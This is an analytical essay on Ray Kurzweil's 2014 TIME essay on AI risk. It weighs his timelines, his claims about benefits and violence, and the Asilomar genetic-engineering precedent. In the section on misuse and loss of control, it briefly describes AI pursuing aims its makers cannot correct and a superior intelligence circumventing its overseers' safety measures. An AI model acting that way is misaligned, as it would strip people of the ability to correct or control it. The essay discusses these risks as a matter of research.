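# Ray Kurzweil's 2014 TIME essay "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence"

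## What did the essay say, and whom was it answering?

The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence" in Time magazine on 19 December 2014. The opinion essay, about 700 words long, replied to the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had both warned that year that artificial intelligence (AI) might destroy humanity. Kurzweil argued that AI, like fire, does both harm and good, and that more than a billion people already have it. He held that society can keep AI safe with guidelines like those biologists wrote for genetic engineering and, above all, with better institutions, and that people therefore have a duty to pursue its benefits. Time's list of his articles, *Ray Kurzweil*, gives the essay a summary that fits its contents better than the title does: "Two great thinkers see danger in AI. Here's how to make it safe."

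### The warnings of 2014

Hawking had set out his reasoning in May 2014 in *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The four wrote that no physical law stops matter from taking a form that computes better than a human brain. A machine with superhuman intelligence could then repeatedly improve its own design, an idea they traced to Irving Good in 1965, and might outwit financial markets or develop weapons that people cannot understand. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

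Musk spoke on 24 October at a conference for the centenary of the aeronautics and astronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Answering a question from the audience, he guessed that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). An existential threat, or existential risk, is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Musk compared AI developers to the man in the stories who has his pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. He wanted some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) summarized his worry as a technology that could quickly escape its inventors' control. In August he had already called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" while recommending *Superintelligence*,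 a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The title refers to AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work.

On 2 December, the BBC aired an interview with Hawking, Rappler reported. Hawking acknowledged that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful. But he thought that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", according to Space Daily's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014). He said that once people had built it, it would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Kurzweil's reply came out seventeen days later.

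### Kurzweil and his earlier quarrel with Bill Joy

Kurzweil was an inventor before he was a forecaster. His 1976 reading machine read print aloud to blind people in a computer voice, and he received the National Medal of Technology in 1999, according to *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the House Committee on Science's record of a hearing at which he testified. By late 2014 he had written five books on AI and was working with Google to build more machine intelligence into its products, according to *KURZWEIL*, Business Insider's report on the essay.

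His forecasts rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which says that information technologies improve exponentially, by a constant factor each year, while most people expect them to improve by a constant amount. He explained the method in a July 2005 lecture, published as Kurzweil (2006), *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril*. He argued that the price of computing falls along a smooth curve even though nobody can predict which wireless standard will win, much as a gas obeys the laws of thermodynamics even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. Exponential progress can also look slow at first. Ten years into the fifteen-year project to read the human genome, he said, scientists had finished about 2% of it, and sceptics felt vindicated. But getting from 1% to 100% takes fewer than seven doublings, and the project finished on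 time. By the same reasoning, he expected a thousand dollars to buy the computing power of a human brain by about 2020, and scientists to understand how the brain thinks by the end of that decade. Together the two estimates put human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can, at the end of the 2020s.

The *Time* essay's argument was nearly as old as these forecasts. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) were threatening to make humans "an endangered species". He wanted researchers to give up, or "relinquish", work on technologies that could copy themselves.

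That October, Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, agreed with more of this than his reputation as an optimist would suggest. He wrote that he had helped bring the dangers to Joy's attention, and that in debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such machines impossible. But he objected to the proposed remedy. Nanotechnology could not be stopped like a single project, he argued, because many laboratories were working towards smaller parts for different reasons. Abandoning the whole field would deny its benefits to the sick and push the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise.

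Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, under which engineers give up a few especially dangerous designs and keep the rest. For example, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had proposed a guideline against building things that can reproduce in the natural environment. He also liked a design in which a self-copying machine has to get its instructions from a secure central server, so that it cannot multiply without permission. He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they infected, but an "immune system" of protective software had developed in response, and he put the damage at well under a tenth of one per cent of the benefit that computers bring.

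Some of the essay's wording dates from 2000, when Kurzweil called technology a "double-edged sword" and said the responsible course was to "realize the promise while managing the peril"; in 2014 he changed "managing" to "controlling". Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, answered Joy by name before Congress and spoke of a "moral imperative" to continue, the phrase that closes the *Time* essay. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gave a full chapter to the promise and peril of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, with separate parts on broad relinquishment, fine-grained relinquishment and protection from "unfriendly" AI. Yet in October 2005 he and Joy argued together in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, as the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) pointed out in *Review of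 The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*.

### The argument, in its own order

Kurzweil opened the essay with earlier dangers. He first encountered existential risk as a child in the 1950s, when he sat under his desk during civil-defence drills. The world had since come to face other such risks, including the possibility that a bioterrorist would create a virus humankind has no defence against. He also gave the older example of fire, which kept people warm but also burned down their villages.

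Kurzweil next argued that AI in the real world was in "1 billion or 2 billion hands", unlike in films, where one or two people or groups fight for control of "the AI", or the AI fights humanity. A child in Africa with a smartphone, he wrote, had more intelligent access to knowledge than the president of the United States had twenty years earlier. He expected use to keep growing until, within a decade, AI was enhancing the mental abilities of virtually everyone. From here on, "wide access" means that very many people use AI and no small group holds it.

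Kurzweil expected groups to keep coming into conflict even with wide access to AI, each using AI, and he thought this was already happening. He took comfort from *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the 2011 book in which the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has declined. Citing the book, Kurzweil said that over six centuries the rate of death in war had fallen by a factor of hundreds and the murder rate by a factor of tens. He suggested that people find this surprising because they now get far better information about what is wrong with the world, partly thanks to AI.

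Kurzweil then cited biotechnology as a precedent. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on safety rules for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. The field had since revised the guidelines, and Kurzweil wrote that they had "worked very well", with no significant problem, accidental or intentional, in 39 years. He judged biotechnology to be perhaps a couple of decades ahead of AI, so its history was a useful guide.

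Kurzweil observed that people were thinking about the ethics of AI before the field existed. Isaac Asimov published his three laws of robotics in a short story in 1942, eight years before Alan Turing's founding paper on machine intelligence. Kurzweil reported that the median AI practitioner in 2014 thought human-level AI was still several decades away, while he himself expected it in 2029. Either estimate left time to devise ethical standards for AI.

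Kurzweil's only technical proposals, made in one sentence, were that developers could clearly define each AI program's mission and build in encrypted safeguards to prevent unauthorised uses. He did not describe how an encrypted safeguard would work. He added that universities and companies were drawing up safety guidelines and had some in place, but he named none of them.

Kurzweil wrote that the most important way to keep AI safe is "to work on our human governance and social institutions". He credited the advance of social ideals with the fall in violence, and he thought that advancing them further was the best way to avoid destructive conflict in future. The essay ends by describing how AI was helping to diagnose disease, develop renewable energy and teach people all over the world, and how it supplied Hawking's voice. Kurzweil concluded that people had "a moral imperative to realize this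 promise while controlling the peril", and that it would not be the first time they had succeeded in doing so.

As a list of premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Humanity has faced existential risks before, and its technologies have always brought harm along with benefit.
2. A billion or more people use AI, no small group controls it, and its use will keep spreading.
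3. People with AI will still fight one another, but violence has fallen steeply over the centuries as social ideals advanced.
4. Guidelines that scientists began in 1975 have kept genetic engineering safe.
5. Human-level AI is about fifteen years away or more, which leaves time to prepare similar guidelines and safeguards for it.
6. AI can do great good, in medicine, energy, education and elsewhere.
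7. So people ought to keep developing AI while they control its dangers, chiefly by improving their institutions, and they can expect to succeed.

Between the sixth line and the seventh, Kurzweil assumed without saying so that AI is similar enough to the earlier cases for success with them to count as evidence about AI. Most of the support he offered is historical, so much of his argument depends on this assumption.

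The future Kurzweil hoped for follows from the second and third premises. In it, a separate machine power never confronts humanity. "We are already a human-machine civilization", he wrote, and he pictured that civilization continuing, with AI strengthening nearly everyone's mind and serving as the main tool against disease and other long-standing problems. Groups would still quarrel, but fewer people would die as a result.

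Despite the essay's title, Kurzweil granted that AI might become an existential threat, and he spent about half the essay on how to keep it safe. He used the remark about a billion or two billion hands only to describe how AI was spreading. A reader can infer from it a system of decentralised defences, in which many people's AIs would check the AIs of attackers, and this resembles what he had said about computer viruses in 2000. But he did not describe such a system in the Time essay or say how the many would stop a dangerous few.

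### Misuse and loss of control

Kurzweil and the men he was answering had somewhat different dangers in mind. The difference is between misuse, where people use AI to do harm, and loss of control, where an AI does harm by pursuing aims its makers did not intend and cannot correct. Hawking and his co-authors had drawn much the same distinction in The Independent, writing that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

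The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a terrorist gets an AI to design a virus, the AI has done what its user wanted, and society can respond by acting on people, through laws, policing, limits on access or better-equipped defenders. In Hawking's scenario, the outcome can happen without anyone wanting it, so arresting someone would not help. The remedy has to lie in the AI itself. Researchers call this alignment, which means making an AI's aims and conduct match what people intend.

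Most of what Kurzweil discussed concerns misuse by people, whether bioterrorists, rival groups with AI on their side or unauthorised users. His proposal to define each program's mission comes closer to addressing loss of control, although he did not say what would keep a system to its mission once it was more intelligent than its makers. He mentioned an AI turning on humanity only as the plot of a film, and set it aside because developers were not bringing AI into the world that way.

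Kurzweil knew the other problem well, however. In the 2005 lecture (Kurzweil, 2006), he described human-level AI that has a copy of its own design and improves it repeatedly and rapidly. He called the possibility that such a system might not share human values "the most daunting challenge". He reasoned that nanotechnology could protect people from engineered viruses, and intelligent machines could protect them from rogue nanotechnology, but nothing would protect them from a hostile intelligence greater than their own. In *The Singularity Is Near* he concluded that "no purely technical strategy" would work, since a greater intelligence can always get around a lesser one's measures. Hibbard quotes this passage in his review of the book and objects that designers could instead build an AI that does not want to get around them.

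In 2005, Kurzweil argued that AI would grow up within human civilization, and partly within human bodies and brains, and would take its values from there, so the best protection was to make that civilization open and democratic. He admitted that this was not foolproof. This view probably explains why the 2014 essay, a reply to Hawking and Musk, puts governance above any technical safeguard, since improving the society that gives AI its values would also shape the AI. But the essay itself gives a different reason for working on institutions, which is to avoid destructive conflict among people.

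## Have the essay's forecasts and figures held up?

Several of the essay's premises are statements of fact or forecasts with dates, and there are now twelve years of evidence on them. They concern when human-level AI would arrive, whose minds AI would enhance by 2024, what good it would do, and how far violence had fallen.

### Human-level AI by 2029

The essay set Kurzweil's date of 2029 against a median expert view of "several decades", which was a fair account of the field. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of experts, including the most cited AI researchers, on when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, 31% of the people they approached replied. The median estimates were a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040,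 eleven years after Kurzweil's date, and a 90% chance by 2075. The essay left out expert opinion on the consequences. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports that the experts saw about a one in three chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

Experts' median forecasts have since shifted too much to show who was right. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 used a stricter milestone, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median forecasts gave it a 50% chance by 2061 and 2060 respectively. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 survey the date moved up to 2047. The forecasts also depend on wording, since the date was 2116 when the same survey asked about the full automation of every occupation, even though an occupation is little more than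 a set of tasks. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about AI.

Kurzweil's own standard has become harder to meet. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges text messages with a machine and with people, and tries to tell them apart. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median humanness ranking must match or beat those of at least two of the people.

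By 2024 Kurzweil was describing a more demanding standard for human-level intelligence. In a Guardian interview quoted by ZME Science, he defined it as the ability of the most skilled humans in a given domain. He expected AI to reach it "in most respects" by 2029, though Oscar-winning screenplays and deep new philosophical insights might take a few more years. On the podcast network TWiT he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) means matching "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time", a standard few people could meet in even two fields.

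AI has already passed an easier version of Kurzweil and Kapor's 2002 test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 284 students and online workers. Each interrogator spent five minutes messaging a person and a machine side by side. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. The journal PNAS has since published the study (Rao, *AI has passed the Turing test*, 2026). Two hours with a chosen judge would be much harder, because the judge would have time to try the tactics that worked best in the experiment, such as saying something strange to see the reaction. But GPT-4.5 is an old model now. In 2025 or earlier, 524 forecasters on the site Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the 2002 test before 2030 (*Before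 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

Kurzweil has kept to 2029 as his date for human-level AI. He told Science Friday that he first predicted it in 1999, and according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian report from September 2026, he still expects it around that year.

Some forecasters now think he was too cautious. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Its main evidence came from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR had estimated that Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable models, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a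 factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly all tasks before 2028. The second milestone is close to Kurzweil's stricter definition and would come at least a year before his date.

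The group estimated these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives the second half of 2027 for the automated researcher. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and the group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These methods are all weakened by their heavy reliance on recent data from one company, some of it self-reported. Lifland and colleagues also wrote quickly and warned of possible errors. Their forecasts also change. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member's date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Others also expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said in October that it was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

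The economist John Quiggin disagrees. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026) compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. Most of the piece is his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which argued that fast progress in computing had not spread to the rest of life. His examples were that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier and that biotechnology had produced nothing to compare with penicillin. This was a good objection to forecasts of a transformed economy. It is less relevant to whether a machine can do mental work, and Quiggin has become more guarded on that question. By late November, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin 2026), he thought it somewhat more plausible that AI would transform coding and mathematics and leave many other fields largely unchanged, but added that "no one can tell for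 sure".

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further and calls it baseless to say that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030. Her reason is that nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to carry out to build something smarter than us. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that her argument would rule out forecasting almost any invention before someone had made it. Developers also already build systems whose inner workings they cannot spell out, so existing AI never met her requirement.

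It is too early to tell whether the 2029 forecast is right, but it has held up much better than the 2040 median. Serious forecasters now predict dates both before and after 2029.

### "We do have time"

Kurzweil offered the 2029 date as reassurance because it left fifteen years to devise ethical standards. Three of those years remain, or perhaps one if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right.

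Even in 2014, the argument that there was enough time was weaker than it looked, because Kurzweil didn't estimate how long the safety work would take. He also relied on central estimates of when human-level AI would arrive, but safety planning has to allow for it arriving earlier. The median expert in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, eight years after the essay.

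AI might also keep improving past human level. When the essay appeared, Business Insider contrasted it with Bostrom's warning that the train "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". Kurzweil agrees about the speed, writing in his summary of an October 2025 lecture, printed in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 to deliver Robert A. Muh Award Lecture*, that computers will reach human level by 2029 "and then quickly soar past us". If so, developers need working safeguards before 2029, because there may be little time to correct mistakes afterwards. Lifland and colleagues judge that the companies are not on track to align an automated AI researcher, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development.

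Kurzweil was right that people had time in 2014. Governments and companies wrote rules in the years that followed, but little of the time he was counting on is left.

### Enhanced minds for "virtually everyone"

The essay forecast that AI would enhance virtually everyone's mental capabilities within a decade, which meant by December 2024. The forecast failed, if only because so many people lacked internet access. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, estimated in *Facts and Figures 2024* that 5.5 billion people were online and 2.6 billion were not. The 2025 edition put the number still offline at 2.2 billion.

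How far the forecast missed depends on what counts as using AI. Today's chatbots did not exist in 2014, so the essay's "1 billion or 2 billion hands" must have belonged mostly to people with smartphones and search engines. By that loose standard, most of the 5.5 billion people online in 2024 used AI. But ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, had only 300 million weekly users in December 2024, according to OpenAI. Use of this newer kind of AI has grown very quickly, to more than a billion people, but most people still don't use it.

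Using AI does not necessarily strengthen the user's mind, either. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some students had a plain chatbot, some had a version that gave hints designed with teachers, and others had only their books and notes. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, while the hinting version largely avoided this loss.

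A well-designed AI tutor can improve learning, not just avoid harming it. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) studied 194 physics students at Harvard. Half took a lesson at home with an AI tutor and half took it in class, then the groups swapped for the next lesson. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The experiment covered only two lessons and tested students straight afterwards, so it does not show that the gains last. Together, the two studies suggest that students gain when the software makes them do the thinking, and can lose when it does the thinking for them.

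Kurzweil might object to an exam without AI, because he expects people to merge with the technology. In the 2025 lecture he compared a future link between brain and cloud to "having a phone, but in your brain", according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. If AI is part of the mind, the practice scores, which AI raised, are the ones that count. But AI is not yet part of anyone's mind, and a student who cannot do the maths alone is also poorly equipped to notice the chatbot's mistakes.

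### Medicine and clean energy

The essay listed diagnosis among AI's benefits, and that claim now has strong experimental support. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests, as a doctor would, before giving a diagnosis. Generalist physicians worked through simulated cases in the same way. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reported that on very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. The gap was smaller on more typical emergency cases, at 80% compared with 47%.

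Those differences are large, and the emergency cases show that the system is good at more than medical puzzles. But simulated patients don't leave out symptoms or refuse tests, and hospitals would send many of the hardest cases to specialists, not generalists. The study measured correct diagnoses in simulation, and only trials with real patients can show whether people live longer or suffer less. AI Forecast Ledger lists the result alongside the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists five years later.

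Kurzweil's more recent medical predictions go far beyond diagnosis. In the 2025 lecture he predicted that simulated trials would replace human trials. He also said that by about 2032 scientific progress would give people back a full year of life for every year they lived, starting with the people most diligent about their health. No result in diagnosis comes close to supporting that.

The essay also credited AI with developing clean, renewable energy, but did not mention the energy that AI uses. Data centres consumed about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that their consumption would roughly double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In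 Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The increase, about three quarters of it from AI facilities, would exceed the electricity France uses in a year.

Kurzweil could still be right, because AI might prevent more emissions than it causes even if it uses a great deal of electricity. The agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that existing AI applications, if industries adopted them widely, could cut emissions by about 5% of the energy sector's total in 2035. It also found no momentum towards adoption on that scale, so for now the savings are much less certain than the electricity demand.

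### The decline of violence

Kurzweil took his figures for the fall in violence, "hundredsfold" for deaths in war and "tensfold" for murders, from Steven Pinker. The murder figure matches Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, where he reports that homicide rates in European countries fell between tenfold and fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century.

The war figure fits less well. Pinker's series for Europe since 1400 does not decline steadily. The death rate rises during the wars of religion, the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, and the great fall comes only after 1945. Worldwide, by Pinker's figures, annual war deaths did fall several hundredfold, from almost 300 per 100,000 people during the Second World War to fewer than one in the early 2000s. But that fall began at an exceptional peak and took about sixty years, which is very different from a long exponential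 decline.

The starting point matters because war deaths have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that most wars are small but a few kill so many people that they dominate any total. An average over a few quiet decades is therefore a poor guide to the underlying danger, much as a decade without a great earthquake is a poor guide to the danger of a fault line.

Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*, applied this reasoning to two thousand years of wars, with deaths scaled to today's population. They found that conflicts killing five million people or more were about ninety years apart on average, with no sign that the rate had changed. If such wars occur at random at that rate, the chance of none in seventy years is e^(−70/90), or about 46%. A peace as long as the one from 1945 to the essay would therefore be almost as likely as not,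 even if the world had become no safer.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset reached a similar result with different data in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018). He modelled the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that long quiet spells like the one after 1945 are common when the risk of war stays constant. The postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence that the risk had changed.

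In *Fooled by Belligerence* (2012), Pinker had already answered an earlier version of Taleb's criticism. He pointed out that his book discusses the heavy tail of war at length and does not predict that great wars will never return. He also argued that his case never depended on great wars alone, since homicide, torture, slavery and many other kinds of violence had declined. This is a good defence of the book, particularly of its homicide figures, which give a reliable trend because they add up many small and mostly separate events.

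It helps Kurzweil much less. He used the trend to reassure readers about the future, an inference Pinker declined to make. And the danger Hawking and Musk had raised, a single event that might end humanity, is far more like a great war than like murder.

The record since the essay has been worse for war than for homicide. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its data begin in 1946, and nearly 160,000 deaths from organised violence. That is about two deaths per 100,000 people, several times the rate of the early 2000s but still a tiny fraction of the rate in the Second World War. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put the global homicide rate at 5.8 per 100,000 in 2021, down from around seven in the early 1990s.

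## Do the safety rules for genetic engineering show that AI can be made safe?

Kurzweil's main evidence that people can keep a dangerous new technology safe was genetic engineering. His TIME essay credited the 1975 Asilomar guidelines with 39 years without significant problems. This supports his case only if the guidelines prevented such problems and AI developers can do what the biologists did.

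### How biologists came to restrict themselves

To make recombinant DNA, scientists use enzymes that cut DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends that cling to any DNA cut in the same way. This lets a scientist splice a gene from one organism into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the foreign gene each time it divides. Drug companies now make insulin with microbes engineered this way.

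*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the controversy to a single experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His laboratory could then have put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and that autumn postponed the *E. coli* step because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

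Within two years, better enzymes had made such experiments easy for many laboratories. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other viral DNA. The request had no legal force and many scientists protested, but everyone complied.

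The moratorium lasted about seven months, until the conference of 24–27 February 1975. The participants agreed that most research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the organisers' summary, set out four levels of precaution. Researchers at the lowest level wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench, while those at the highest worked behind airlocks, under negative air pressure, and showered on the way out. As a second barrier, called biological containment, scientists would use bacteria and plasmids too weak to spread outside the laboratory, so that an escaped microbe would die.

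The summary also listed experiments too dangerous to do with the containment then available, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful. Berg later said the conference let research go ahead "under a yellow light", according to Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us*. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the call for the moratorium.

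The next day a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules for the laboratories it funded. Full guidelines followed in 1976. They were precise enough to check. At the middle level of biological containment, they allowed no more than about one bacterium in 100 million to survive outside the laboratory. NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that private companies followed the rules voluntarily. NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated.

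### Did the rules prevent accidents?

Kurzweil described the accident record fairly. Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had done millions of experiments without incident and that nobody had documented a hazard to public health. Medicine is a partial exception. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania after doctors gave him an engineered virus. That was a serious failure, but a different kind of harm from the one the conference had feared, which was a microbe that would spread.

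It is much harder to credit the rules with the good record. The most useful study of the question, *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), appeared seven months after the essay and examined what AI safety could learn from the episode. Katja Grace interviewed Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore, among others, and concluded that the specific dangers that prompted the conference were close to non-existent, or "effectively nonexistent" in the words of MIRI, the AI safety institute that published the study. Berg and Singer had already conceded that the people who saw no risk in 1975 were right.

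If the experiments were harmless, a clean record was certain with or without rules, so it cannot show that the rules worked. Some made-up numbers show what follows for someone who was unsure in 1975. Suppose this person gave even odds that the experiments were dangerous and, if they were, even odds that the rules would work. Suppose also that dangerous experiments had a 60% chance of causing no disaster in 39 years under good rules, and a 10% chance under useless ones. After 39 clean years, the probability that the experiments were harmless all along is

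0.5 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1) = 74%.

On these numbers, the clean record is evidence that the technology was safe. It lowers the probability that the experiments were dangerous and the rules prevented harm from 25% to 22%.

NIH loosened the rules after 1978 and accidents still did not follow, which supports the same conclusion. But NIH loosened them mainly where experience had shown the work to be safe, so the lack of accidents is weak evidence about the most dangerous pathogens.

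Grace also thought the precautions would have helped somewhat if the danger had been real, although the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. How much they helped would depend on the harm. Suppose microbes escape about once a month and better procedures halve the chance. That halves the problem if the microbe causes a stomach ache, but if it destroys civilisation, the kind of harm Hawking and Musk were worried about, the procedures have only delayed the disaster by about a month.

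Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it wrote the guidelines, argued that nobody should judge the conference by the hazards that failed to appear, because the participants could not have known that they wouldn't. This is a fair defence of the participants' caution, but it also rules out Kurzweil's argument, because he judges the conference by the absence of those hazards.

Genetic engineering had attracted many biochemists with little training in handling microbes, and some moved cultures by sucking them into a glass tube by mouth. Asilomar led them to adopt safer habits, which Berg considers one of its most important results. Scientists also stopped valuable work in response to a published letter, accepted burdensome rules, and relaxed them as evidence came in. The precedent shows that researchers can restrain themselves in time, but not that their restraint would have contained a serious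 danger.

### Weapons and the 2014 funding pause

Kurzweil's claim also covered intentional harm, where it is much weaker. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, though one working group did warn about military uses. Baltimore later said they had believed, "somewhat naively", that every country was keeping to the treaty against such weapons, according to Jacobsen (2026), in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*.

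The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 while starting a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025) adds that even before the Asilomar conference, the programme had a branch, called FERMENT, for making weapons with recombinant DNA. The historian Matthew Cobb reports that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in the secret work (Cobb 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, an account of the conference's fiftieth-anniversary meeting).

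In Kurzweil's defence, no government is known to have attacked another with a biological weapon since the treaty took effect in 1975, and Baltimore told Grace that natural organisms still made more promising weapons than engineered ones. But a superpower secretly trying to turn the technology into weapons is surely a significant intentional problem. Rules for careful researchers could not have stopped that effort, and they could not stop the bioterrorist with a new virus whom Kurzweil mentioned at the start of the essay.

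The American government had also just shown that it considered the existing rules inadequate. On 17 October 2014, two months before the essay, the White House paused new funding for "gain-of-function" studies that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or more contagious in mammals. The pause followed accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories that summer. NIH lifted it in December 2017.

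This doesn't refute what Kurzweil said about recombinant DNA. The summer's accidents did not involve engineered microbes, and researchers can make a virus more dangerous without splicing genes, for example by passing it from animal to animal. But some gain-of-function work does use recombinant methods, and the pause showed that officials still thought it could cause a pandemic. By 2014, the field's clean record was weak evidence that its most dangerous experiments were safe.

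### How AI differs from the biology of 1975

In biology, the people doing the experiments warned of the risks, and several of them were or became Nobel laureates. In 2015, Grace thought AI was different because AI researchers rarely led the work on its risks. That difference has since shrunk. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

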